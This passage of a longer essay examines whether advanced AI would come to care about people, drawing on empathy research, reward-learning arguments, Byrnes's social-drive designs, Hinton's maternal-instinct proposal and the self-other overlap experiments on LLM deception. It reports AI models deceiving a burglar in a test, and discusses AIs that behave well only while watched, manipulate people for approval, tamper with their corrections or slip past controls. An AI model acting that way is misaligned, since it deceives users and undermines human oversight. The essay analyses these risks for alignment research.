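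He also wondered about regularisation, which penalises large weights throughout learning. In the calculation above, suppose the learner minimises its squared errors plus the sum of its squared weights. After one example of each case, it values another's good fortune at $\tfrac18$ and its own at only $\tfrac58$. So a little spillover remains, but the learner also undervalues its own good fortune. After a hundred examples of each, the spillover is about 0.003. A penalty like this can slow the correction, but it can't preserve much spillover once the learner has a lot of experience.

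Spillover would also last if another's welfare actually predicted the agent's own. If other people's good fortune brings the agent an average reward of 0.3, the agent will learn to value it at 0.3. One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that children learn kindness this way, because a small child does better when those around her are happy. Byrnes replied that people readily drop what they learned from childhood incentives. As a boy he would have got into trouble for driving a car, but when he was old enough he started driving without a second thought. He added that teenagers are notorious for ignoring their parents' well-being even while they still depend on it. The same objection applies to an AI that values people because their welfare predicts its rewards, since further learning would remove that regard once their welfare stopped predicting those rewards.

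Some false alarms do too little harm to be worth unlearning. For example, you may tense your stomach when you see a stranger take a punch. If a flash in the corner of your eye comes before a real blow only 2% of the time, tensing at every flash means about fifty needless twitches for each useful one, which is worthwhile because a twitch takes so little effort. Byrnes thinks the brain therefore learns only slowly from such errors. But he thinks it puts far more effort into judging whether a plan is good or bad, so the fact that people still flinch doesn't mean they will give something up to spare the stranger.

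The remaining possibility is that some mechanism blocks the correction. Byrnes guessed that the brain detects when a thought is an empathic simulation and withholds the error signal, an idea he has since developed into a proposal for building social drives into AI. Millidge replied with a partly similar idea. He suggested that the brain starts with the spillover, checks whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and then supplies its own reward or punishment. He also agreed that strong optimisation would eliminate the original effect, which he described as a "natural hook" that designers could strengthen.

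That is a much weaker claim than premise 3 needs. If concern lasts only where something protects it, evolution protected it in humans, and developers would have to protect it in an AI. A more capable AI may lose its concern sooner, because a better learner needs fewer examples to tell its own interests from other people's. But Byrnes's correction requires the agent to keep learning from the relevant rewards, so an AI whose developers stopped training it early would keep whatever spillover remained at that point.

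### The shared circuit

In his November 2025 interview, Sutskever based his version of the argument on the idea that it is efficient to model others with the same circuit we use to model ourselves. He cited mirror neurons and people's empathy for animals as evidence, though he conceded that some might think this empathy isn't strong enough.

Efficiency is a good reason to expect shared concepts. A language model already uses one network to write the lines of both a murderer and a detective. But efficiency is not a reason to leave a wrong estimate of reward uncorrected. In the calculation above, the agent kept its shared concept and removed the spillover by changing three weights. Millidge's mechanism also requires the agent to have its own learned reward model. In the same interview, Sutskever told Patel that value functions, which estimate how well things are going before the final result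 is known, didn't yet play a very prominent part in AI training.

Elsewhere in the interview, Sutskever puzzled over how evolution made people care about their standing with others. He had considered whether the genome picks out a location in the brain and makes people care about whatever is represented there. He rejected the idea because some children lose half of their brain and all the usual regions then develop in the other half. If sharing a circuit were enough to produce social motives in general, those motives wouldn't be so mysterious. Sutskever didn't say that concern for others works like the desire for approval, but his puzzle is a reason to doubt that an AI would pick up human social motives merely by modelling humans.

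Patel objected that most sentient beings would be AIs, and expected there to be trillions and eventually quadrillions of them. With eight billion people and one quadrillion AIs, an AI that cared equally about every sentient being would give people one part in 125,000 of its concern. If it cared about others because they resembled it, as in Millidge's theory, people might get even less, since other AIs would be more like it.

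Sutskever replied that care for sentient life should be on a short list of ideas for companies to consider, and that capping the power of the strongest systems would help. If the first several very powerful AIs cared about sentient life, he thought things could go well "at least for quite some time". He suggested that in the longer run people might have to become partly AI, a solution he said he didn't like.

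### What mirror neurons show

Mirror neurons are cells that fire both when an animal does something and when it watches another do the same thing. Researchers first found them in monkeys grasping objects, and popular writers soon used them to explain human kindness.

Later work supports a more modest view of mirror neurons. In *What Happened to Mirror Neurons?* (2022), Heyes and Catmur reviewed a decade of research and concluded that the brain areas containing these cells help people copy movements and distinguish one type of grip from another, but don't help them work out what somebody intends. They also concluded that mirror neurons arise through ordinary learning, when someone repeatedly sees an action while doing it, as a baby does when a parent imitates her. Heyes told BrainFacts, in *What Scientists Learned Amid the Fluctuating Fad in Mirror Neurons Research*, that this makes it very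 easy to create mirror neurons and to stop them working as such.

Millidge expects mirror neurons for a similar reason. If a world model has one concept of grasping, some cells will respond to grasping no matter who does it. Such a cell is evidence that the brain uses a shared concept, but it isn't evidence about whether the observer wants someone else's grasp to succeed.

Pain is a more relevant case, because pain is already bad for the one who feels it. Early brain scans showed that feeling pain and seeing someone else in pain activate some of the same regions. In *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) looked at the finer pattern of activity. They applied painful heat to the forearms and feet of 28 people. They also showed them photographs of injured hands and feet and asked them to imagine the injuries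 happening to their own bodies. One pattern of activity distinguished the strongest heat from the weakest in every participant. When the researchers applied that pattern to the photographs, it ranked the worst injuries above the mildest in only 32% of participants, no better than chance. A second pattern tracked the severity of the photographed injuries as well as the first tracked the heat, but it did not track the heat. This second pattern involved regions that people use to think about others' thoughts.

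The difference between heat and photographs may explain some of this result. But the result still makes it hard to argue that the brain stores the two kinds of pain too close together for a reward model to learn to separate them.

Averages may also hide differences between people. Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, report that as many as a quarter of people say they feel pain when they see someone else in pain. They scanned the brains of such people and others while a cue announced an electric shock, either to the participant or, supposedly, to the experimenter. When a computer classified whose shock it was from participants' brain activity, it was less accurate for those who feel others' pain. Earlier studies found that these people also catch other people's emotions more easily, but aren't necessarily better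 at deliberately taking someone's perspective. So even among healthy people, the tendency to share others' feelings can vary separately from the ability to understand them.

### Rats that give up food

In *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others*, Church (1959) ran an experiment that comes close to testing what Millidge and Byrnes disagree about. Rats that were pressing a bar slowed down when another rat was shocked, but they soon got used to it. Church then gave some rats six brief shocks, each after another rat had been shocked for 30 seconds. These rats slowed down sharply when the other rat was shocked, and the effect gradually weakened but was still present ten days later. Rats whose own shocks weren't paired with another rat's slowed down less.

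The rats' first reaction to another rat's pain faded, as Byrnes would expect, and a much stronger one developed when that pain predicted the observer's own. Scientific American's *Do Animals Feel Empathy?* asks whether the rats were worried about their companions or afraid for themselves. Church's comparison suggests that much of their reaction was fear for themselves.

The best evidence for Millidge's view comes from recordings of single cells. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, recorded from a brain region that in humans is active both when they are in pain and when they see others in pain. Of 59 cells that responded to another rat's shock, 28 also responded when a laser hurt the observing rat. A program trained to estimate the strength of the other rat's shock from these recordings could also estimate the strength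 of the observer's own pain. Millidge's theory depends on this kind of shared code, which brain scans may miss because they pool the activity of millions of neurons at each point.

As Byrnes predicts, activity in the region also weakened over repeated trials when the other rat got a shock, but not when the observer itself was in pain. This region also directs attention, and *Neural signals implicated in the processing of appetitive and aversive events* (2022) points out that some of the cells active in both cases may simply be drawing the rat's attention to something important.

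Rats do sometimes give up a lever they prefer to spare another rat, though. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (2020), by Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues, rats could get food from either of two levers. Once a rat had shown which lever it preferred, the experimenters made that lever also shock a neighbouring rat. Nine of 24 rats switched to the other lever significantly more often than chance would explain, and they used the harmful one between 25% and 80% less. Most of the change came on the first day and lasted for the other two. When the neighbour received shocks that didn't depend on the lever, none of eight rats switched. Rats that had felt shocks themselves avoided the harmful lever more strongly.

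Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues also found that the rats would take one pellet instead of two to avoid harming a neighbour, but not one instead of three. *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress* (2018) found that rats were more likely to hold back from pressing a lever when it would shock them than when it would shock another rat, so they were not mistaking the other rat's shock for their own.

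It is hard to say whether this is concern. A rat may switch levers because it dislikes the sound of squealing, in which case learning has no error to correct, since the squealing really is unpleasant every time. *Exploring rodent prosociality* (Charron, Talbot and Plamondon, 2025) also says the findings need more replication. It describes a later version in which a rat could either take food and shock its neighbour or do neither. Females tended to deliver more shocks for food than males did. Whatever their motive, the rats have an evolved system for responding to one another's distress, which an AI might lack even if it learned the way they do.

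### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. People with psychopathy can often work out what others think and want while caring little about what happens to them.

Psychopathic offenders may even be able to simulate other people's feelings when they choose to. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned psychopathic offenders while they watched films of hands touching affectionately, hurting each other or pushing each other away. When the offenders simply watched, the brain regions they used for their own actions and feelings responded less than the same regions did in other men. When the experimenters asked them to feel what the people in the films felt, most of the difference disappeared. This suggests that they lack the tendency to simulate feelings unprompted more than they lack the ability, and that having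 the ability had not made them kind.

Millidge thinks psychopathy is mainly a fault in the learned reward model, and that the lack of concern for others is one of its results. He disagrees with the popular picture of the psychopath as a normal mind without empathy, because psychopathy often comes with dulled emotions, reckless risk-taking and difficulty learning from punishment. If he is right, an AI that learned well from its rewards might not resemble a psychopath.

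The reply weakens the comparison but gives little support to the idea that concern arises on its own. People who learn normally from reward and punishment also have whatever social drives evolution gave them, while an AI could learn that way without those drives. Studies of people therefore can't easily show what good learning would produce without such drives.

Sutskever told Patel about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. He could still talk well and solve small puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever took this to suggest that emotions help people judge how well they are doing, and a capable AI might well need something that does the same job. But the man had lost the ability to manage his *own* affairs. A person needs some sense of what is good for him to act at all, and he can have that without caring what happens to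 anyone else.

### Enemies, strangers and the powerless

Most people care about others, but they can stop. Yudkowsky thinks human sympathy is on by default, though evolution also left people able to kill enemies without qualms. Millidge describes a study that measured the brain activity of Israeli and Palestinian adolescents when they saw people in pain. Both groups responded at first to pain on either side. A moment later, their response to the other side fell and their response to their own side rose. Millidge reasons that people must learn whom to exclude from their sympathy, since evolution couldn't have encoded in advance who their enemies would be. He adds that mass killings usually follow a long campaign to make the victims seem less than human.

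This gives some support to both sides of the argument. The early response is evidence that people react to others' pain before deciding whether they want to. But if years of conflict hadn't taught these adolescents to stop reacting altogether, something was probably protecting the response from correction, as Byrnes supposes.

Understanding can also produce the opposite of concern. In a 2006 experiment by Tania Singer and colleagues, people played a game with one fair partner and one unfair partner, then watched both receive painful shocks. Men's brains responded much less to the unfair player's pain, and regions linked to reward became more active. A commenter on Byrnes's essay describes a gentler case, in which you turn a losing game around at the last minute, imagine your opponent's dismay quite accurately, and chuckle. Imagining the dismay more accurately wouldn't make you share it.

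People can also avoid concern without suppressing it, by not having the thoughts that would trigger it. A commenter on Millidge's essay who enjoys hamburgers doesn't seek out how the meat is made, expecting that watching it would spoil them. One of Byrnes's commenters noted that people lose almost nothing by ignoring the feelings of someone who has no power. A master can go for years without wondering about his servant's moods, though the servant has to keep track of his. An AI would likewise have reason to model people's feelings as long as those people could help or hinder it. If they no longer could, it might stop, and any concern that depended on the modelling would then rarely arise.

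## From 2022: designs that would give an AI social or parental drives

If a good learner drops its concern for others unless something protects that concern, developers who want an AI to care about people will have to build the protection. Byrnes has worked on this since 2022. He assumes that somebody will eventually build an AI that learns the way the human brain does, and will need to know what reward function to give it. He cites humans as evidence that a good one exists. The brain's reward function makes pain bad and food good, and some of its dozens of innate drives lead people to comfort a crying friend.

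### Concern that learning doesn't remove

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes holds that a desire lasts only if it matches a real pattern in the reward function. The agent in the earlier calculation had no such pattern to find, so it stopped valuing other people's good fortune. Now suppose the reward function also pays the agent an amount $s$ whenever something good happens to someone else. The weights must satisfy

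$$w_{\text{event}} + w_{\text{self}} = 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_{\text{event}} + w_{\text{other}} = s$$

and the smallest ones that do are

$$\left(\tfrac{1+s}{3},\ \tfrac{2-s}{3},\ \tfrac{2s-1}{3}\right)$$

If $s$ is 0.4, the agent learns to value another's good fortune at 0.4, and further experience only makes that estimate more precise. Learning therefore maintains this kind of concern, whereas it gradually removed the accidental kind.

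In Byrnes's account, an agent rewarded for caring about people need not be selfish, because reward shapes what the brain wants, and the brain then wants the thing itself. For example, someone who hopes a friend will recover wouldn't take a drug that made her falsely believe the friend had recovered.

The calculation assumes that something can detect another's good fortune, which is the hard part. Byrnes explains the difficulty with spiders. A brain can have a built-in detector for a big spider in view, but not for one that has just crawled under the bed. If only the sight of a spider brought a penalty, you could close your eyes and feel better, and you would soon learn not to mind spiders you can't see. Byrnes thinks the brain avoids this with an extra learning system between the detector and the reward signal. This system learns which thoughts go with seeing a spider, and triggers a real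 penalty when you believe one is near. Because the penalty is real, the rest of the brain has no error to correct.

He thinks social drives work in the same way. Built-in detectors respond to faces, voices and the way people walk. Learning extends them to a friend who isn't in the room, so news of her illness hurts even if you only read it in a letter. Byrnes attributes these drives to a small circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep parts of the brain that also handle hunger and pain. The circuit is his hypothesis, and nobody has yet confirmed it. On his account, its rewards depend on whether you regard someone as a friend or an enemy, and on whether they are thinking about you:

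| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: you want them to be happy | Approval reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation reward: you want to pick a fight |

For an AI, Byrnes would leave out the bottom row by fixing the setting at "friend". He thinks such an AI could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But if the circuit works by briefly simulating what others feel, an AI that had never felt spite might simulate spiteful people badly, so he thinks it might need a little spite.

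### When sympathy makes people look away

Sympathy reward makes a friend's suffering unpleasant for you. You can end the unpleasantness by helping her or by thinking about something else. A hospital manager who hates walking through a crowded waiting room might hire more nurses or take the cheaper option of using the back stairs.

Byrnes describes several other ways to get the same relief. You can come to see the sufferer as an enemy or as unimportant, or convince yourself that she is doing fine. You can also stop seeing her as a person, perhaps by fixing on a deformity instead of her face. He therefore thinks that the drive behind compassion also motivates dehumanisation, and that the real puzzle is why anyone pays attention to a suffering friend. Part of his answer is approval reward, because people enjoy thinking of themselves as compassionate, and part is anxiety, which can hold your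 attention on something you would prefer to ignore. An AI with sympathy reward but nothing like these might become very good at avoiding people who suffer instead of helping them.

The drive can also respond to the wrong things. Byrnes jokes about a campaign for teddy bear welfare, and gives the serious example of Blake Lemoine, the engineer who tried to help Google's chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. Byrnes would tune an AI to care specifically about people and leave animals to the people who care about them, whereas Sutskever hoped for an AI that cares about all sentient life.

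Even an AI that never looked away from suffering could be dangerous if sympathy reward were its only social drive. It would want people to feel good, whether or not they had chosen the cause. Byrnes notes that sympathy gives people some motive to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink. A superintelligence with the same motive and nothing to restrain it might keep everybody drugged, or replace humanity with something that feels pleasure more efficiently.

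### Approval and the search for status

Byrnes thinks approval reward is what usually stops people from drugging their friends. It makes you want the people you like and admire to think well of you, even when they aren't there. Some people care how Jesus or a cartoon character would judge them. So a drive that begins with other people's reactions can grow into pride in being a certain sort of person. Someone who takes pride in respecting her friends' choices won't slip pills into their drinks, even if the pills would cheer them up.

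Approval reward goes wrong when it becomes status-seeking. An AI that wanted people's admiration might find it easier to manipulate them than to deserve it. In the extreme case, it could alter their brains so that they adored it more than anyone has ever adored anything.

Such an AI might also behave well only while somebody could catch it behaving badly. Byrnes considered both sides of this in 2026. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feels ashamed, which might not restrain a superintelligence that was certain nobody would catch it. But he also feels this shame about lies that the other person wouldn't mind, and it hardly bothers him to annoy people when he is sure he is right. He infers that he is motivated mostly by pride in being honest and less by fear of discovery. He tentatively concludes that motives like this can survive in an AI vastly more powerful than people,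 but only if its designers set them up correctly.

That setup depends on how the AI comes to be proud of particular things. Byrnes imagines a man, Bob, who is proud of his knowledge of wine. Bob may have become an expert to impress friends who admire wine experts, or he may have loved wine first, come to admire others who knew about it, and then felt proud of resembling them. Byrnes distrusts the first route for an AI, because *seeming* honest is easier to learn than being honest and wins the same approval. He prefers the second route, in which a designer could give the AI an innate dislike of being confused, hoping this would grow into pride in finding out the truth and telling people about it.

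### What Byrnes has not solved

The patterns of activity in a learned world model aren't labeled. One of them might represent "she is pleased with me", but an engineer would have to find it among an enormous number of others before connecting a reward to it. Byrnes has suggested ways to look for such patterns inside a trained system, but he has no detailed model of human emotions to guide the search.

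The AI would also keep learning, so its designers would have to decide whether to keep correcting its sense of what is good. If they do, it may come to want whatever produces a favourable correction, including tampering with the source of the corrections. If they stop, it will have to apply that sense to technologies and ideas that no correction covered. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept. He also doesn't know how strong sympathy reward should be, since it does nothing if it is too weak and leads to the drugged population if it is too strong.

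He currently favours building an AI with roughly human social drives that thinks about how to protect the world from dangerous AI and tells people its conclusions frankly. He expects even this plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse. The programme is still only a design, for an AI that would keep learning from rewards throughout its life. Developers of today's language models instead train them to play a kind character.

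### Hinton's maternal instincts

In August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, proposed giving a superintelligence something like maternal instincts. Speaking at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, he said that people would not be able to keep a superintelligence submissive, because it would be clever enough to get around any controls. He said the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

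A baby can't pay its mother or punish her. She gets up at night when it cries because evolution has made the crying hard for her to bear and the baby's contentment rewarding. The baby is as weak as Hume's imaginary creatures, but it does well because its mother cares about it. Hinton has since repeated the idea in lectures and interviews. He often adds that the heads of technology companies picture a superintelligence as a brilliant assistant they could always fire, when they should picture themselves as the baby.

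Hinton also thinks that a superintelligence with this instinct would keep it, even if it could rewrite its own code. He argues that a mother would refuse to switch off her maternal instinct because she wouldn't want her baby to die. Similarly, in a thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to be killed.

By this reasoning, an AI would keep whatever instinct it already has, including any mistakes in it. Reed warblers will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own eggs out of the nest, because its gaping mouth and rapid calls trigger their urge to feed. Suppose an AI's instinct responded to certain signs of human need, and the AI became attached to something it had found or made that showed those signs more strongly than people do. It would not want to give up that attachment, just as a mother does not want to give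 up her attachment to her child.

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows how to build such an instinct. Hinton accepts this and says researchers should work on it. He has also argued that rival countries could share what they learn, since none of them wants AI to take over and the methods for making an AI kind may be separate from those for making it clever. Byrnes's programme is one attempt to find a method. He thinks engineering love wouldn't differ in any interesting way from engineering sympathy and approval rewards.

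Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of one of LeCun's own ideas. LeCun would hard-wire an AI so that it could only pursue objectives people gave it, within limits that included submission to humans and empathy. But Hinton's AI would do what it thought was good for people, as a mother does for her baby, rather than submit to them.

Parental care is also selective. A mother bear protecting her cubs may attack hikers. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy has documented that human mothers have often abandoned newborns when they didn't have enough food or help. Hamilton's rule explains why evolution favoured care for one's own offspring, but an AI has no offspring. Its designers would have to make it treat eight billion strangers, many of them in conflict with one another, as its children.

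A partial reply is that an instinct that evolved for relatives can extend well beyond them. People love adopted children, and LeCun pointed out that the parental drive also leads humans to look after the helpless young of other species. But the instinct extends unevenly, so a person who loves a puppy may still eat pork.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, raised a different objection at the same conference. She thought Hinton had framed the matter wrongly and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A baby can get its mother to feed it, but it has no say in where the family lives. Most parents accept being in charge of everything because it is temporary, but people would never grow up to be the equals of a superintelligence. A defender could answer that good parents let their children decide as much as they can, but that depends on respect for a child's choices, which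 even very loving parents can lack. On Byrnes's account, that respect would have to come from something more like approval reward.

### Training a model to treat "you" and "Bob" alike

No one has built Hinton's maternal AI or Byrnes's reward function, but researchers have tested some of the ideas behind them in far simpler systems. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) draws on brain studies of people who make extreme sacrifices for strangers. These people respond to their own distress and to other people's in unusually similar ways in a brain region involved in empathy. The researchers, at the company AE Studio, wondered whether a language model would become more honest if it represented itself and others more alike. They had first described the method in July 2024, according to *Reducing LLM deception at scale with self-other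 overlap fine-tuning* (Carauleanu, de Lucena and colleagues, 2025).

They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one pair, "you" plan to steal an item and have to point out a room to yourself, and then Bob plans to steal it and you have to point out a room to Bob. The model reads both, and the researchers record the numbers that one of its layers produces each time. Training then adjusts the model to reduce

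$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{self}} - a_i^{\text{other}}\right)^2$$

where $a_i^{\text{self}}$ and $a_i^{\text{other}}$ are the $i$-th numbers from the two readings. Nothing in this formula mentions honesty.

In the test's story, the model is in a house with a burglar called Bob. Only the model knows which room holds an expensive object and which holds a cheap one, and it wants to steal the expensive one. Bob asks where the expensive object is. The researchers counted the answer as deceptive if it sent him to the cheap one. They trained each of three models five separate times and tested every trained version on 250 variations of the story, with objects and rooms that it hadn't seen in training. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of adjustable values.

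| Model | Deceptive answers before | When told to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

After training, the models could still tell themselves from Bob. In a separate test, the model and Bob had seen the same object in different places, and the model had to say where Bob thought it was. The two smaller models always answered correctly, and the largest did so 95% of the time. The two larger models' scores on a general test of ability fell by about 5%. In a new story about a treasure hunt, the two larger models never deceived after training, but Mistral, the smallest, still did so more than 99% of the time.

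These effects are large, but the training may not have made the models more honest. If you plan to steal an espresso machine and have to point out a room to yourself, you name the room with the espresso machine. A model that has learned to treat Bob's question like its own will name that room too, and the researchers will score it as honest. Carauleanu and colleagues give an example on their website that fits this explanation. After training, a model correctly directs Bob to the dining room, then adds that the plastic fork in the bedroom is "a decoy to mislead others".

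Mistral's scores support the same conclusion. A model that picked a room at random would deceive Bob half the time. In three of seven reworded versions of the story, Mistral deceived him less often than that even before training, so there was little sign of a deceptive policy to remove. Training still lowered its deception rate to between 3% and 7%. Mistral seems to have learned to name the room with the valuable object, regardless of how it behaved before training.

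The researchers compared their training only with leaving the models untrained and with asking them to be honest. A better comparison would have been ordinary training on examples of correct answers, which might have worked just as well. When someone on the forum LessWrong criticized the methodology, Vaiana replied that the paper was meant to show only that the method could remove deception under the paper's conditions, not that it was better than other methods. The method did remove deception, at least as the paper measures it.

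The group's second experiment shows how different overlap can be from concern. Two simple software agents move around a space with two landmarks, a goal and a trap. The first agent knows which is which, and the second follows it. The researchers trained the first agent to lure its follower into the trap, then added the overlap training while still rewarding it for luring. Afterwards it behaved much more like an agent that had never had a reason to deceive. But here "self" meant a situation with the follower out of sight, and "other" meant the same situation with the follower nearby. The training pushed the agent to respond to both in the same way, so it may have stopped deceiving its follower by learning to ignore it and go straight to the goal, as an agent with no follower would.

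Carauleanu and colleagues suggest that future training could bring a model's representation of its own preferences closer to its representation of the user's. That would be nearer to concern, but the model could end up wanting for itself what the user wants, just as modelling a friend's love of chocolate can make you want the chocolate. None of their experiments tested whether a model would choose someone else's good over its own for that person's sake. A model could tell Bob the truth without caring what happens to him, and a model that cared about the owner of the house might well lie to Bob.

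### Frog and Toad

Self-other overlap training pushes a network to represent itself and others in similar ways. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, a master's dissertation at the University of Bath, looked for cases where this happens without such training. The dissertation uses a simple game in which two characters, Frog and Toad, travel together. Rough ground drains their energy, and a character with none left is stuck. The world scrolls forward only if both keep moving, so each has a reason to rescue the other. Frog can hop, jump for flies to regain energy, leap over rough ground, or give up one unit of energy so that Toad gains two.

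Wyrick generated about six million game positions, labelled each with roughly the best move for Frog, and trained small networks to predict the labels. There were 50 designs with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 50 artificial neurons each, and Wyrick saved over 3,500 snapshots of them during training. To find mirror neurons, Wyrick measured how much each neuron's average activity rose when only Frog was in distress and when only Toad was. The neuron's score is the smaller of the two rises:

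$$\text{score} = \min(\Delta_{\text{Frog}},\ \Delta_{\text{Toad}})$$

A neuron that reacts strongly to Frog's trouble but not at all to Toad's therefore scores zero. One network that Wyrick studied closely had two hidden layers of 17 neurons and chose the labelled move 92% of the time. Four neurons in its first layer responded clearly to either character's distress.

All four of those mirror neurons fed a neuron in the second layer that led almost exclusively to leaping, which gets Frog off the rough ground. Wyrick calls this a self-preservation circuit. One route to helping Toad relied on neurons that distinguish Toad's distress from Frog's and took nothing from the mirror neurons. Another combined mirror neurons with distinguishing ones, though its strongest input came from a neuron that responds mainly to Toad's distress. So the shared signal by itself led Frog to save himself, and helping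 Toad also required a signal for which of them was in trouble. In one of the training runs, the average mirror score peaked early and then fell as the network got better at the game, as you would expect if Byrnes is right that learning separates one's own case from other people's.

There is also a simpler explanation for the mirror neurons. The game normally marks Frog with a 4 and Toad with a 5 when they hop, but marks either one with a 9 when in distress. A neuron that detects 9s will respond to both characters, and more strongly when there are two 9s, as these neurons did. It needn't represent anything about the self or another. Wyrick grants that the network has no awareness of being an agent. It also had nothing to gain or lose by helping Toad, since it was trained to match labels that specified when to help. Wyrick reports finding similar patterns in transformers, the type of network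 behind language models, but there too a shared response wouldn't show what goals the model has for the other party.

### Caring about a partner who doesn't care back

Albarracin and colleagues set their agents' concern by hand, as the number $\lambda$, so their 2026 study shows the effects of built-in concern. They paired agents for 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and repeated each pairing 25 times. Two selfish agents almost never both cooperated, whether or not they learned to predict each other. When the researchers kept the same prediction machinery and raised $\lambda$ to 0.6, both agents cooperated in 95% of rounds.

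Cooperation rose quite suddenly as concern increased. In a series of games between equally caring agents, both cooperated in about 20% of rounds when $\lambda$ was 0.3, 53% at 0.4 and 83% at 0.5. Better prediction helped most near the middle of this range. When one agent was at 0.4 and its partner at 0.7, learning about each other raised mutual cooperation from 47% to 53%.

Looking further ahead could increase or reduce cooperation. Against Tit for Tat, an agent with $\lambda$ at 0.3 cooperated 47% of the time when it considered only the current round and 95% of the time when it also considered the next one, because it could predict that its partner would reciprocate. Between two equally caring agents whose moves depended little on each other's, giving one of them more foresight slightly reduced cooperation. So a cleverer agent in these games isn't automatically kinder or crueller, but it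 is better at choosing the moves that its partner's behaviour rewards.

When the researchers paired an agent at 0.6 with a selfish one, the caring agent cooperated, its partner defected, and the caring agent ended up almost 5 points a round behind, the largest gap the game allows. In a separate test against a partner that always defected, the caring agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and still cooperated.

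This follows from the payoffs. If the partner is certain to defect, cooperating gives the agent 0 and the partner 5, for a weighted value of $5\lambda$. Defecting gives each of them 1, for a weighted value of 1. The agent therefore cooperates whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.2, whereas it needs a $\lambda$ above 0.4 to cooperate with a partner who is certain to cooperate. So in a single round, an agent with a $\lambda$ of 0.3 that always chose the option with the higher weighted value would defect against a partner it knew would cooperate, and cooperate with one it knew would defect. This is because the agent loses only 1 point by cooperating with a defector, who gains 4, but loses 2 points by cooperating with a cooperator, who gains 3.

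If a powerful AI cared about people in this fixed way, anyone who could convincingly display need could exploit it. Byrnes sees the same weakness in sympathy reward, because a person can manipulate someone who cares about them by feeling or faking the right emotions. Other AIs could also exploit a caring AI, and if it kept giving way to indifferent ones, it might lose the power it needed to protect anyone.

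These agents are far from superintelligent. They have two possible moves, the researchers tell them exactly what each outcome is worth to their partner, and they can't change their own $\lambda$. An AI in the world would have to work out what is good for people, and it might be able to rewrite its own values. The games show that adding concern can change what an agent does with its predictions, but not how to put a reliable $\lambda$ into a system whose values nobody writes down.

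Albarracin and colleagues propose letting $\lambda$ rise or fall with the partner's behavior, so that an agent could withdraw its concern from someone who exploits it. That would protect the agent, but it could also bring back Hume's problem. People who had nothing left to offer a superintelligence would return as little as a cheat does, so an AI that adjusted its concern by what it got back would stop caring about both. It would need to distinguish people who won't reciprocate from people who can't, as a mother does when she feeds a baby who gives her nothing in return.

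## From 2023: ants, trade and whether people would still be useful

People who compare humanity to ants assume that a powerful AI would neither value people nor need anything from them. The physicist Stephen Hawking used the comparison in October 2015, when a teacher asked him on Reddit what to tell students about AI. "The real risk with AI isn’t malice but competence", he replied, in an exchange reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. He said that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project doesn't hate ants but will still flood an anthill in the valley. Elon Musk made the same point using the example of an anthill in the path of a new road. Musk had earlier suggested that AIs would see people as house cats, which is a happier prospect because owners love their cats even when there are no mice to catch.

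### What ants could do for us

A common reply to the suggestion that a powerful AI might trade with people is that people don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), Katja Grace disputes the usual explanation for this, which is that ants have nothing we want that we couldn't simply take. She thinks ants could mostly offer work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue to a crack in a wall, and killing them wouldn't get any of it done.

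Grace estimated what it would cost to have ants clean a cafeteria floor. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She raised the wage to $5 a day, since the ants would want more than they could get by foraging. To estimate how much a colony could move, she used meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony clears a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so a colony could clean it for about $5 a day. Human cleaners in America charge around $35 an hour.

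Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate. People can't explain a job to ants or offer payment for it, and an ant may not remember a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to us, and Grace thinks useful bargains need very few shared ideas. For example, if we could offer the ants in a kitchen a plate of honey in the garden for leaving at once, both sides would gain.

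But communication doesn't guarantee trade. Dogs understand a good deal of what people want and will work for treats, yet people own them, breed them for obedience and often kill strays. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved. Grace is right that nobody can carry labour off like goods, but someone strong enough can force others to work and give them only what they need to keep working.

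Grace also concedes that ants can do many things we can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people do. She writes that people would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to us if ants could communicate. She expects people to keep some niche uses for a while, because an AI may become very powerful before it can do every human job. Even an unskilled creature can sometimes help by getting out of the way, but people could bargain over this only while the AI would find it harder to remove them by force than to make a deal.

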